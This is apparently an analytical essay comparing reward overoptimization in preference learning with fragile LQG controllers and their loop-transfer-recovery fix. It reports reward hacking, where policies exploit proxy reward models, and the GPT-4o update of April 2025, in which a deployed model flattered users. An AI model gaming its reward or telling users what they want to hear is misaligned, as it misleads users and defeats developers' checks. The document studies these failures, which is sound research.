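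Their theorem uses a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing their rewards, and the optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes. Its average gain Δ over the reference policy then satisfies

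Δ ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice. One bound comes from the KL budget and uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus log E[exp(f)], with this expectation taken under the old one. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy R is normally distributed, so the logarithm is at most t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

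Δ ≤ K/t + ts²/2

This holds for every t, and the best choice, t = √(2K)/s, turns the right-hand side into s√(2K).

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can expect only the average reward μ from it. The gain so can't exceed the expected advantage of the best suitable response among those compared. A similar calculation, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, bounds this advantage by s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This matches the rule that the largest of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

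Because of the logarithm, more data raises the maximum gain only slowly. With p = 1, the most favorable case, the maximum is 3.9 standard deviations with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million, an increase of 38% for a thousand times the data.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence K should grow like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. If it grows more slowly, the developer misses possible improvement, and if it grows faster, the policy risks overoptimization. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only 0.69 more units of KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, where K is about log n − 1, this means doubling the number of samples. The rule doesn't determine the starting level of K, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. If p is uncertain by a factor of 100, K is uncertain by 4.6, which is more than the whole KL divergence of best-of-100 sampling.

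The theorem also sets only an upper limit on the gain and does not predict a fall in true quality. To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the gold reward on average, because every policy's average proxy score equals its average gold reward. The danger in a large budget comes from reward models that fall short of this ideal, and the evidence that overoptimizing them does harm is experimental.

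In their own experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the gain at the n that gave the highest gold score in best-of-n sampling. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peak gains, and about 95% to 96% when the labels were noisy, with about a third differing from the noiseless ones. Replacing best-of-n sampling with an idealized form of reinforcement learning made almost no difference.

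These fits firmly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained only 57% and 80% of the variation in the main test. They distinguish √(log M) from log M much less well. For the smallest proxy model, √(log M) explained 99.2% and log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log M fit slightly better. Over this range of M, √(log M) is nearly a straight line in log M, so the two are hard to distinguish with only ten models. In the tests on the larger proxy models, √(log M) fit better.

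In the theorem, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas these proxy models scored new responses to new prompts. They succeeded only because they generalized, which the theorem represents very crudely through p. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. The measured benefit may therefore come mostly from a greater variety of prompts. And since they fitted the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, the advice on budgets has less direct support than the law for the gain. They leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

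### Checking the gold standard

One example from Gao and colleagues shows how far a gold model's scores can be from human judgment. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, the highest of the three, though most people would pick the sponge.

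A single riddle proves little about averages over many prompts, but the problem is general. Optimization can also exploit errors that the gold model and the proxy share, and the resulting rise in gold score would look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another. Their curves also leave out the gap between the labels and what people intend. True quality could therefore start to fall earlier than synthetic experiments suggest.

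A study with newer models has the same weakness. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to pick the better of two stories. Their 32-billion-parameter gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. It still gave high ratings to a policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold judge also clearly favored the best policy from one of the two main types of judge over the best from the other, but a different model rated the two policies almost evenly, 42 to 38.

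The rating curves in that study also vary in shape. One policy, trained by a judge that writes out its reasoning, climbed to a rating of 803 and ended at 501. Policies trained by judges that answer directly usually lost less. Their ratings fell by an average of 60 points from peak to end, compared with 130 for policies trained by reasoning judges, and several runs were still at or near their peak when training stopped. In separate runs, weakening the KL penalty by a factor of 50 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Ratings in these runs were probably still rising, and longer training might have shown a fall.

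Other work finds plateaus and immediate declines. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. When they optimized a policy against one model, the improvement stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimizing against an imperfect proxy can make true quality rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

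*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a decline in quality, measured against correct answers instead of a gold model. During training, a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while the proxy reward rose, with the KL divergence still below 0.01. Over the whole run, on a pool of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became longer and used more citations and legal jargon. This result can't be an artifact of a flawed gold model, though legal questions with known answers are easier to grade than most tasks preference learning is used for.

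Choi and colleagues used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. In most of their tests, one rater's scores served as the proxy and the other raters' average as true quality. They used a sample of rated items to predict the gain on other items with the formula Ad + Bd², in the notation used here. This is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with B in place of −β, and it predicted the gain better than Ad alone. But they tested it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, about half that of best-of-2 sampling. Their data support the initial rise and its first bend, but Choi and colleagues make no forecast for strong optimization.

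### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-known failure of a deployed product, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Lambert quotes a reply in which the model treated a user's claim to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" as a serious insight.

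OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals with different weights, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

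OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. The new model also did well in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, so the trial relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward, and a model trained to earn approval would be expected to pass it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user trial had gone well. According to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and was overruled because users of the new version kept coming back.

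Overall scores can hide a failure of this kind even when they are accurate. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies that succeeded at their task more often as training went on, while one type of error also became more common. Because average quality did not decline, tracking it would not have revealed the problem.

It remains unclear whether GPT-4o was overoptimized as in the curves above. OpenAI changed the reward itself, and in its two statements it did not give the weights of the signals or show how quality changed during training. Less training on the new mixture might have produced a better model, or the mixture may have been wrong from the start. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It listed the user ratings, the handling of memory, and fresher data among the changes that may have contributed, but did not report how much each mattered.

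## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) describes a controller that acts on an estimate and loses its margins as the designer makes it more aggressive. In preference learning, a policy trained on an estimate similarly loses true quality as the developer optimizes harder. We can match the parts of the two systems one by one and check whether the same mathematics produces both failures.

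### Matching the parts

| LQG control | Preference learning |
|---|---|
| State estimate x̂ | Reward model's score |
| Controller | Policy |
| Cheap control (deviations cost much more than effort) | Weak KL penalty (small β) |
| Plant that differs from its model | Reward model that differs from true quality |
| Gain margin | Error tolerance |

The third row fits best. Reducing the penalty on control effort or on departure from the reference policy produces stronger action in response to the same estimate. Both methods are forms of certainty equivalence, because neither optimization accounts for uncertainty in the estimate. The feedback gain K does not depend on the noise, and the exact solution for the policy multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β) whether the score r rests on thousands of similar comparisons or on none.

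The comparison in the first row is looser. A Kalman filter estimates the plant's state from moment to moment for a controller whose objective is known, whereas a reward model estimates the objective itself. The error in Doyle's example is in the filter's model of the plant, so a reward model is arguably closer to that model than to the state estimate x̂. The filter also keeps correcting its estimate with new measurements, while developers often leave the reward model fixed as the policy trains.

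A published comparison supports pairing the reward model with the plant model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) studies agents that learn a simulator from data and then train a policy entirely inside it. The paper matches the true world with the true reward, the simulator with the reward model, and the "reality gap" (the policy's drop in performance outside the simulator) with reward hacking. It calls this a perfect analogy, but its experiments cover only simulators.

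*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the language model as the system, human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. This describes a feedback loop as long as people keep rating the model's output. With a fixed reward model, nobody measures true quality during training, so the developer relies on what the reward model learned from earlier ratings.

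The objective in control is also less certain than the table suggests. In *Maximum Principles*, Recht (2026) compares optimal control to reward shaping, because engineers look for a solvable problem that is "close enough to what you really want." A quadratic cost is thus a proxy too, and an engineer could overoptimize it. But this doesn't explain why the loop fails in Doyle's example, where the cost is assumed to be exactly right.

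### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose two numbers describe each response: its accuracy x, and its length y, measured from the ideal length so that negative values mean too short. Under the reference policy, x and y are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. True quality rises with accuracy and falls with the square of the distance from the ideal length:

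true reward = x − (c/2)y²

The constant c sets how much length matters. The reward model has learned a straight-line rule:

proxy reward = x + ey

The error e is the credit the preference model wrongly gives for extra length. This error could come from the training data. If the rated responses came from a terser model, with an average y of −0.5, most of them really would be better if they were longer. A straight line fitted to their rewards by least squares would have e = 0.5c, and collecting more ratings of such responses would not reduce it.

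Now optimize with a KL penalty coefficient of 1/s, so that a larger s means harder optimization. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(s(x + ey)). For a normal distribution, this shifts the mean and leaves the spread unchanged. Average accuracy rises from 0 to s and average length from 0 to se, which adds s²e² to the average of y². The gains over the reference policy are

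gain in proxy reward = s(1 + e²)

gain in true reward = s − (c/2)s²e²

The benefit from accuracy grows in proportion to s, but the harm from excess length grows in proportion to s². The true gain therefore peaks at s = 1/(ce²) and falls to zero at twice that value. With c = 1 and e = 0.5, the gain peaks at 2 when s = 4 and returns to 0 at s = 8. At s = 16, the policy is 16 points worse than the reference policy, although its proxy score is 20 points higher.

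Testing the reward model on the reference policy's responses would give little warning. On those responses, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.73 with e = 0.5 and 0.82 with e = 0. Yet at s = 16, the first proxy produces a loss of 16 points and the second a gain of 16.

We can also fix s and ask how large e may be before the true gain disappears. The answer is the error tolerance:

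largest tolerable e = √(2/(cs))

| s | KL penalty coefficient | Error tolerance (c = 1) | KL divergence at that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 20,200 |

The last row is far outside the range of real preference training, but it illustrates that no fixed error is safe at every strength of optimization. Quadrupling s halves the tolerance. In Doyle's system, if the filter stays the same and q is already large, quadrupling q roughly halves the amount by which the plant's gain may exceed its modeled value. The match is partly a coincidence, because if quality fell with the fourth power of y instead of the square, the tolerance would shrink faster, roughly as s to the power −3/4.

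The two systems behave differently at their most cautious settings. As s approaches zero, the tolerance grows without limit because the policy barely moves from a reference policy that already works, so a developer worried about the reward model can always optimize less. Doyle's plant is unstable without feedback, so an engineer can't switch the controller off, and even the most cautious LQG design for it has a small gain margin.

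Errors that are each too small to notice can together use up the tolerance. Suppose k independent features each have an ideal value, as length does, and the reward model gives each of them the same wrong credit e. The harms add up, so the tolerance for each feature falls to √(2/(cks)). Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a language model of the kind developers turn into reward models. With k = 4,096, c = 1 and s = 2, the tolerance for each feature is 1/64, and the KL divergence at that point is still only 4. Real features are neither independent nor equally important, so 1/64 is only a rough indication of the effect.

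The example also reproduces a formula from the experiments. The KL divergence is s²(1 + e²)/2, so with d for its square root, the true gain becomes

d√(2/(1 + e²)) − d²ce²/(1 + e²)

This is the formula d(α − βd) that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. Larger errors reduce α and increase β. The example uses the exact solution for a KL penalty, which reinforcement learning is supposed to approximate, but they found that a formula with a logarithm fit reinforcement learning better. So the example shows how a rise and fall can happen but does not fully explain the measured curves.

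### When the effect disappears

Overoptimization in this example depends on the curvature of true quality. With c = 0, the true gain is s for any e. The proxy still overstates the gain by se², but harder optimization never makes the policy worse.

This holds for any two linear rewards on normally distributed features of equal variance. Optimization shifts the mean in the direction of the proxy, and true reward rises steadily as long as the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart. A proxy pointing roughly the right way is good enough, though progress is slow if the angle is large. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' case of independent, normally distributed noise, true reward falls short of what the proxy predicts but does not decline.

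Linearity isn't sufficient when the policy can run into a boundary. Consider another small illustration, in which a reference policy chooses equally often among three responses:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2.2 |

The average true reward starts at 1. Optimization first moves probability from A to B and C, which raises the average to about 1.40. Once A has almost no probability left, optimization can raise the proxy further only by moving probability from B to C, which lowers the true reward back toward 1. The average proxy and true rewards are both linear in the three probabilities, but the direction of movement changes because no probability can drop below zero.

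In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues found the same geometry in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a shape with flat faces and corners. As the policy is optimized harder for the proxy reward, it reaches a face and then moves along it. If the angle between the true and proxy rewards is large enough, the policy ends up at a corner where the true reward is lower than it was earlier on the path.

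One study tested 30,400 combinations of environment and reward, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The proxies were mixtures of the true reward and a second random one. The percentage depends on that choice, so it doesn't estimate the risk for language models. The results do show that a decline can occur without any curvature in the reward, although it often doesn't occur.

### Instability and selection

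None of these examples has a feedback loop like Doyle's, in which each control action adds to the error in the estimate used for the next one. If a controller acted only once, a plant 5.6% stronger than expected would overshoot by 5.6%. When the controller acts repeatedly in Doyle's loop, the same error produces a growing oscillation or drift.

Reward overoptimization can occur without repetition. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall at large n in best-of-n sampling, which has no training loop. The score fell because the method selects responses that the proxy scores too highly.

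Decision theorists call the underlying effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth on average 0.85 less than its estimate.

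*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for systems that propose several changes, measure them and keep the best. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ the average maximum of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of candidates. If the selection uses fresh test cases, then

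true advantage of the winner over the average candidate = h²σκ

overstatement of its gain = (1 − h²)σκ

With 100 candidates, κ is about 2.5. If half the variance in scores reflects true quality, the winner is better than the average candidate by about 1.25σ, but its measured gain is about 2.5σ. The curse therefore explains why proxy reward rises faster than true quality. It doesn't by itself explain why true quality falls, since the true gain, h²σκ, is never negative.

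Selecting on noise can do harm when most of the alternatives are worse than what the system already has. The same paper considers a change that lowers quality by one point, measured with a random error that has a standard deviation of one point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 points on average. A system that accepts every apparent improvement would therefore accumulate harmful changes. Something similar may happen in reinforcement learning, because many responses that a well-trained reference policy almost never produces are bad. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, every candidate comes from the reference policy.

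According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. This method moves noisy estimates toward the group average, which removes the expected disappointment if the assumptions are right. But if all the estimates are equally noisy, they shrink by the same factor, so the forecast becomes less biased but the same option still wins. To change the choice, the decision-maker has to know which estimates are less reliable.

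Control can fail through selection as well as through instability. Dann and colleagues used a standard method to learn simulators for four control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and trained policies inside them. In three of the four tasks, the policies failed to achieve meaningful performance in the original environment. Dann and colleagues attribute the failures to policies exploiting errors in the simulator. They point out that a simulator could be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial event, which a policy could learn to bring about repeatedly. This failure has more in common with reward hacking than Doyle's does.

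### Wrong numbers and wrong forms

Doyle broke only one of the assumptions that make the Kalman filter optimal. His controller used the right kind of model, but one number in it was wrong.

Reward models also often have the wrong functional form. The straight-line proxy in the worked example cannot represent an ideal length, so more data from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rule. Real reward models are far more flexible, but they still have to extrapolate to responses unlike any in their data. They also assume that all annotators share a single scale of quality, which may be wrong.

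Standard checks can miss errors of this kind. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined a method in which researchers fit a model to past data, use it to choose a policy, and then use a fitted model to estimate the policy's benefit. Of the 55 *Management Science* papers they examined, 53 relied on this method. Common justifications were that the model was accurate on held-out data, that past decisions had been random, that the model was flexible enough to include the truth, and that the policy was chosen and evaluated on separate samples. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example that meets all these conditions and still produces an arbitrarily large false gain.

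The bias in that example comes from regularization, a standard protection against overfitting that pulls estimates toward zero where data are scarce. The bias is small on the historical data, but a new policy can concentrate its decisions where the bias is large and favorable. A second model trained on a separate sample will have the same bias.

They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using artificial data in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. With the usual method, they still estimated stable gains of about 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had estimated gains of 22% to 75%, but the usual method would have produced large estimates even if there were no real gains. This doesn't mean that the published gains were false, and one of the research teams later showed with a more reliable method that there were real gains.

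Splitting the data would also fail in the worked example. Two reward models trained on separate halves of the terse responses would both learn e = 0.5c, so both would predict the same exaggerated gain. Agreement between independently trained reward models is good evidence against random error, but weak evidence against an error that comes from using the same kind of data or network for both.

### When acting on the estimate is good enough

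Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give the best argument for trusting an estimate. They consider an engineer who estimates the plant's matrices from data and then designs the controller as if the estimates were exact. If no matrix is off by more than ε, the extra cost compared with the ideal controller is at most

Cε²

where C depends on the plant and the cost function. The bound holds for LQR and LQG, but only when ε is small enough.

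The square appears because the ideal controller minimizes the cost. Near a minimum the cost is almost flat, so a small mistake in the feedback gain K raises it only in proportion to the square of the mistake, and the mistake in K is proportional to the estimation error ε. The best previous guarantee, for an LQR controller designed to be robust to model error, was proportional to ε. Since ε typically shrinks as 1/√N with N data points, the bound on the extra cost shrinks as 1/N for certainty equivalence and as 1/√N for the robust controller.

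The theorem covers only very small ε. For LQG, let Γ be one plus the largest norm among the plant, controller and filter matrices. The theorem requires ε to be smaller than a bound that contains 1/Γ¹¹. If Γ is 10 and the penalty matrix Q has norm 1, the guarantee covers errors of at most 10⁻¹¹. This limit comes from the proof, and actual loops usually tolerate much more. Still, Mania and colleagues stress that the robust controller's guarantee covers considerably larger errors, and they conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate.

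Their theorem doesn't contradict Doyle's, because a gain margin has to hold for a whole class of systems, while their bound depends on the particular plant and controller. Every stable loop tolerates some error, but no single amount is tolerable for all loops. In Doyle's system, Γ grows as the controller and filter become more aggressive, so the permitted ε shrinks.

The worked example has the same pattern. Compared with a proxy that has no length error, the loss in true reward is (c/2)s²e². The loss is quadratic in the error e and negligible when e is small, but for a given error it grows with the square of the optimization strength s.

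Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for preference learning in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They train the policy directly on the estimated rewards or preferences, with no allowance for uncertainty, under a KL penalty with coefficient β. The data needed to come within δ of the best achievable objective then grows as 1/δ, compared with 1/δ² for ordinary reinforcement learning without the penalty. This is because, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy changes no response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so data from the reference policy also covers everything the new policy is likely to do.

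The KL penalty in their objective can only lower a policy's score, and it is zero for the reference policy. A policy within δ of the best objective therefore has a true reward at most δ below the reference policy's. This is close to a guarantee against overoptimization, but it has two limitations. In the online case, the bound contains the factor exp(1/β), which grows very quickly as the penalty weakens. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the true preferences. The straight-line proxy in the worked example violates that assumption, and real reward models may too.

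Recht, who proved the 2019 theorem with two coauthors, has since become much more skeptical of optimal control. *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), Recht's lecture post from March, calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" because the controller becomes exceptionally fragile once it acts on an estimated state. Recht argues that optimization gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor" and that designers who only minimize cost get fragile results. In Recht's view, robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programs.

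"Exceptionally fragile" is too strong as a general description of LQG, since some LQG designs have usable margins. But the 2019 theorem does not refute the broader point, because it applies when the engineer's model is already very accurate, and the optimization itself does not reveal whether it is. The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments show that reward models of ordinary quality can be too inaccurate for the optimization applied to them. A developer can check for this by having people judge the optimized policy's responses, provided the policy was not trained to win that kind of judgment. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update did not fully meet that condition.

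## Making the estimator less optimal to regain robustness

In his 1978 note, Doyle suggested designing the Kalman filter for noise that does not exist and accepting a less accurate estimate. Doyle and Gunter Stein turned the idea into a procedure in *Robustness with Observers* (1979). According to *About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator* (Ursu and Toader, 2026), the label LQG/LTR first appeared in a 1981 paper by Doyle and Stein. LTR stands for loop transfer recovery, because the procedure recovers the loop that LQR would have if every state were measured.

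### Fictitious noise at the plant's input

Harvey, Safonov and colleagues (1979), in *Optimal Linear Control*, describe the procedure in the final report of a Honeywell research program for the US Navy. The engineer first designs an LQR controller K as usual. The filter design then replaces the intensity of the real disturbances, Q₀, with

Q₀ + q²BVBᵀ

B is the matrix through which the control input acts on the state, and V is any positive definite matrix (for a single input, V can be 1). The added term represents random disturbances that enter the plant at the same point as the control signal. The number q sets their strength and is unrelated to the weight q in Doyle's cost. The engineer raises q until the margins are good enough. As q goes to infinity, the margins approach those of LQR, which guarantees 60 degrees of phase margin and tolerates any increase in gain.

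An ordinary filter predicts the state partly from the controller's commands, so a wrong plant gain corrupts the estimate in Doyle's loop. If random disturbances keep entering at the plant's input, the commands don't accurately reflect what the plant received, and the optimal filter gives more weight to the measurement.

The algebra for one input and one sensor makes this precise. Let G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B be the plant's transfer function, which gives its response from input to measurement. As q grows, the filter gain L becomes proportional to qB, and therefore

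L / (1 + C(sI − A)⁻¹L) → B / G(s)

When the two sides are equal, the part of the estimate that depends on the command cancels, and what remains is

x̂ = (sI − A)⁻¹B · y/G(s)

Suppose the real plant responds m times as strongly as the model. Control action u then produces the measurement y = mG(s)u, and the formula gives x̂ = m(sI − A)⁻¹Bu. This is the true state, even though the filter doesn't use the value of m. *Nonlinear Feedback Linearization and LQG/LTR Control* (2025) applies the same condition to a generator connected to a power grid, and uses the fictitious noise to allow for dynamics missing from the model.

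Dividing by G(s) inverts the plant, recovering its input from the measurement. This works only if the inverse is stable. The zeros of G(s), the values of s at which it equals zero, become poles of the inverse, so they need negative real parts. A plant with this property is called minimum phase. Doyle's plant qualifies even though it is unstable, because its transfer function, 1/(s − 1)², has no zeros. *Feedback Control Methods for a Single Machine Infinite Bus System* (2020) therefore limits the procedure to plants without zeros in the right half-plane. Many plants with such zeros first move in the wrong direction, like an aircraft that sinks before it climbs. A delay like the one in the shower's pipe is also an obstacle, because undoing it would require future measurements.

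### The direction of the noise

Whether adding noise restores robustness depends on where the noise enters the plant. In Doyle's example with all weights and intensities at 1, the LQG loop tolerates a plant gain up to 5.6% above the modeled value. If the designer raises the assumed disturbance intensity to 10¹² but keeps its original direction, in which it pushes both states equally, the gain margin shrinks to about 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the designer instead adds fictitious noise of the same intensity at the input, where it pushes only the second state, the gain margin grows to 167.7. The loop also stays stable when the gain falls to 0.474 of its nominal value, almost the same limit as LQR's 0.472.

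In Doyle's original direction, the filter corrects both estimates by the same amount however strong the noise is, so L never lines up with B, whose entries are 0 and 1. With noise at the input, the upper limit on m is

m < 1 + √(1 + q²) / (f(2 + √(3 + 2√(1 + q²))))

where f = 4.24 is the feedback gain from Doyle's example. For large q this grows only as √q/6, so a generous margin needs a great deal of fictitious noise. The table shows what the noise does to performance. The last column gives the average LQG cost when the model is exactly right and the real disturbances are the original ones.

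| q | Loop stable for | Average cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m from 0.92 to 1.056 | 1 |
| 10 | m from 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.5 |
| 100 | m from 0.60 to 2.45 | 27 |
| 1,000 | m from 0.52 to 6.05 | 600 |

A gain margin of 2, the usual rule of thumb, needs a q of about 52 and makes the cost 13 times higher. A filter with a large gain follows the measurement closely, so it also passes on the sensor's noise. Harvey and colleagues describe the choice of q as a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the estimate. For this plant, the optimal filter is barely usable because a 6% error in the gain makes the true cost infinite, but the robust filters have a high cost.

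Other plants allow a better trade-off between optimality and robustness. *Closed-Loop Control of a Piezo-Fluidic Amplifier* (2020) describes a controller for a device that steers a large flow with a small one. With an assumed disturbance 10 times as strong as the sensor noise, the design had a gain margin of about 9 and a phase margin of 80 degrees. However, a digital controller, which works in discrete time steps, may be unable to recover the LQR loop fully, according to the paper.

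### A recovered loop that tolerates no loss of mass

Loop transfer recovery restores LQR's margins against gain and phase errors at the plant's input, but other errors can still destabilize the loop. Ursu and Toader reproduce results from an earlier study of an active car suspension with a sensor that measures its travel. The table shows how far the mass resting on the suspension could change before the loop became unstable.

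| Controller | Tolerated increase | Tolerated decrease |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | 382% | 100% |
| LQG | 3.31% | 100% |
| LQG with recovery | 523% | 0% |

Recovery fixed the weakness of the LQG design but introduced one that neither of the other controllers had. This suspension would have a problem when passengers got out and the car became lighter.

Ursu and Toader explain the failure with a simplified model of a single mass, arguing that the very large filter gain can destabilize the loop when the real parameters, particularly the sensor's coefficient, are smaller than the modeled ones. But their stability condition, written out in full, holds for every positive value of that coefficient. The coefficient would have to change sign to cause instability, so the simplified model does not explain the results in the table.

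A likelier cause is that the suspension is not minimum phase. Standard models treat the tire as a spring with no damping. This gives the transfer function from actuator force to suspension travel zeros on the imaginary axis, at the frequency √(k/M), where k is the tire's stiffness and M is the total mass of body and wheel. With a large q, the filter acquires poles close to these zeros, so oscillations hardly die out. A change in mass moves the zeros, and if a heavier body damps the oscillations slightly, a lighter one should make them grow. That would fit the one-sided result, though Ursu and Toader do not give the suspension's equations. An engineer should test a recovered loop against changes in physical parameters as well as in gain.

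### Reinforcement learning finds the same fragile controller

Doyle's loop contains a filter with an explicit plant model, so a controller learned from experience might avoid the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a digital version of Doyle's plant. Their policy was a small system with four adjustable numbers that turned measurements into control actions, and its reward was the negative of the LQG cost. They started from 30,000 random settings, improved each with 100 gradient steps on the expected reward, and kept the best. To save time, they calculated the expected reward exactly from the plant's equations instead of estimating it from simulations.

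The learned policy came within 8.3% of the optimal cost, and it was almost as fragile as the optimal controller.

| | LQG controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain range | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070 degrees | 0.331 degrees |
| Disk margin | 1.0007 | 1.009 |

The disk margin here is a multiplicative factor, so a value of 1.1 would mean that the loop tolerates gains between 1/1.1 and 1.1, along with some combinations of gain and phase errors. The learned policy never used a model of the plant, so the fragility comes from the objective, which rewards average performance on one exact plant and doesn't require the controller to work on any other.

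Venkataraman and Seiler found a similar problem in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, which is stable without control. The LQG disk margin was 1.0091, and 25 training runs produced policies with margins between 1.0131 and 1.31. Doyle had said that cases like this were easy to construct.

Venkataraman and Seiler's remedy is to vary the plant during training. They multiply each control input by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and b, and average the reward over many values of δ. A policy that is unstable anywhere in that range would have an average reward of negative infinity, so in principle training rules it out. When they strengthened the ordinary disturbance instead, the margins got worse, as they do for LQG on this plant. They conclude that outside disturbances can't substitute for uncertainty about the plant, but loop transfer recovery shows that disturbances in the right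 direction can.

The perturbations restored part of the margin. The paper shows the results only in plots, where the disk margin and the cost both increase with b. In an earlier version, Venkataraman and Seiler used pure random search, and the best policy trained without perturbations had a disk margin of 1.0058. With perturbations of up to 50%, the plotted margins stay below 1.6, and the costs stay below 3.5 million, compared with an optimum of 137,300. The trade-off was better for the flexible aircraft, where margins rose to at most 2.5 while the cost less than doubled.

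### Giving up fit to preference data

Loop transfer recovery accepts a higher mean squared estimation error under the real noise to make the whole loop more robust. The counterpart in preference learning would be a reward model that fits the recorded comparisons less well but stays more reliable when a policy is optimized against it.

The example of accuracy and length shows that giving up some fit for robustness can be worthwhile. On the terse responses, a reward model that ignored length would have a mean squared error 50% higher than the one that learned to reward it. Yet under strong optimization, the model that ignores length keeps improving the policy, while the better-fitting one ruins it. The designer has to know which feature to drop, though, because ignoring accuracy instead would be disastrous.

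The closest experimental match is *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which used adversarial training, meaning training a model on inputs built to fool it. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out preferences than the ordinary one, but the policies trained with it were better according to a language model acting as judge, and they moved less far from the reference policy per token. Compared with a medium-strength version, the strongest one fit the preferences less well and kept policies closer to the reference policy, but policy quality was about the same, with no significant gain.

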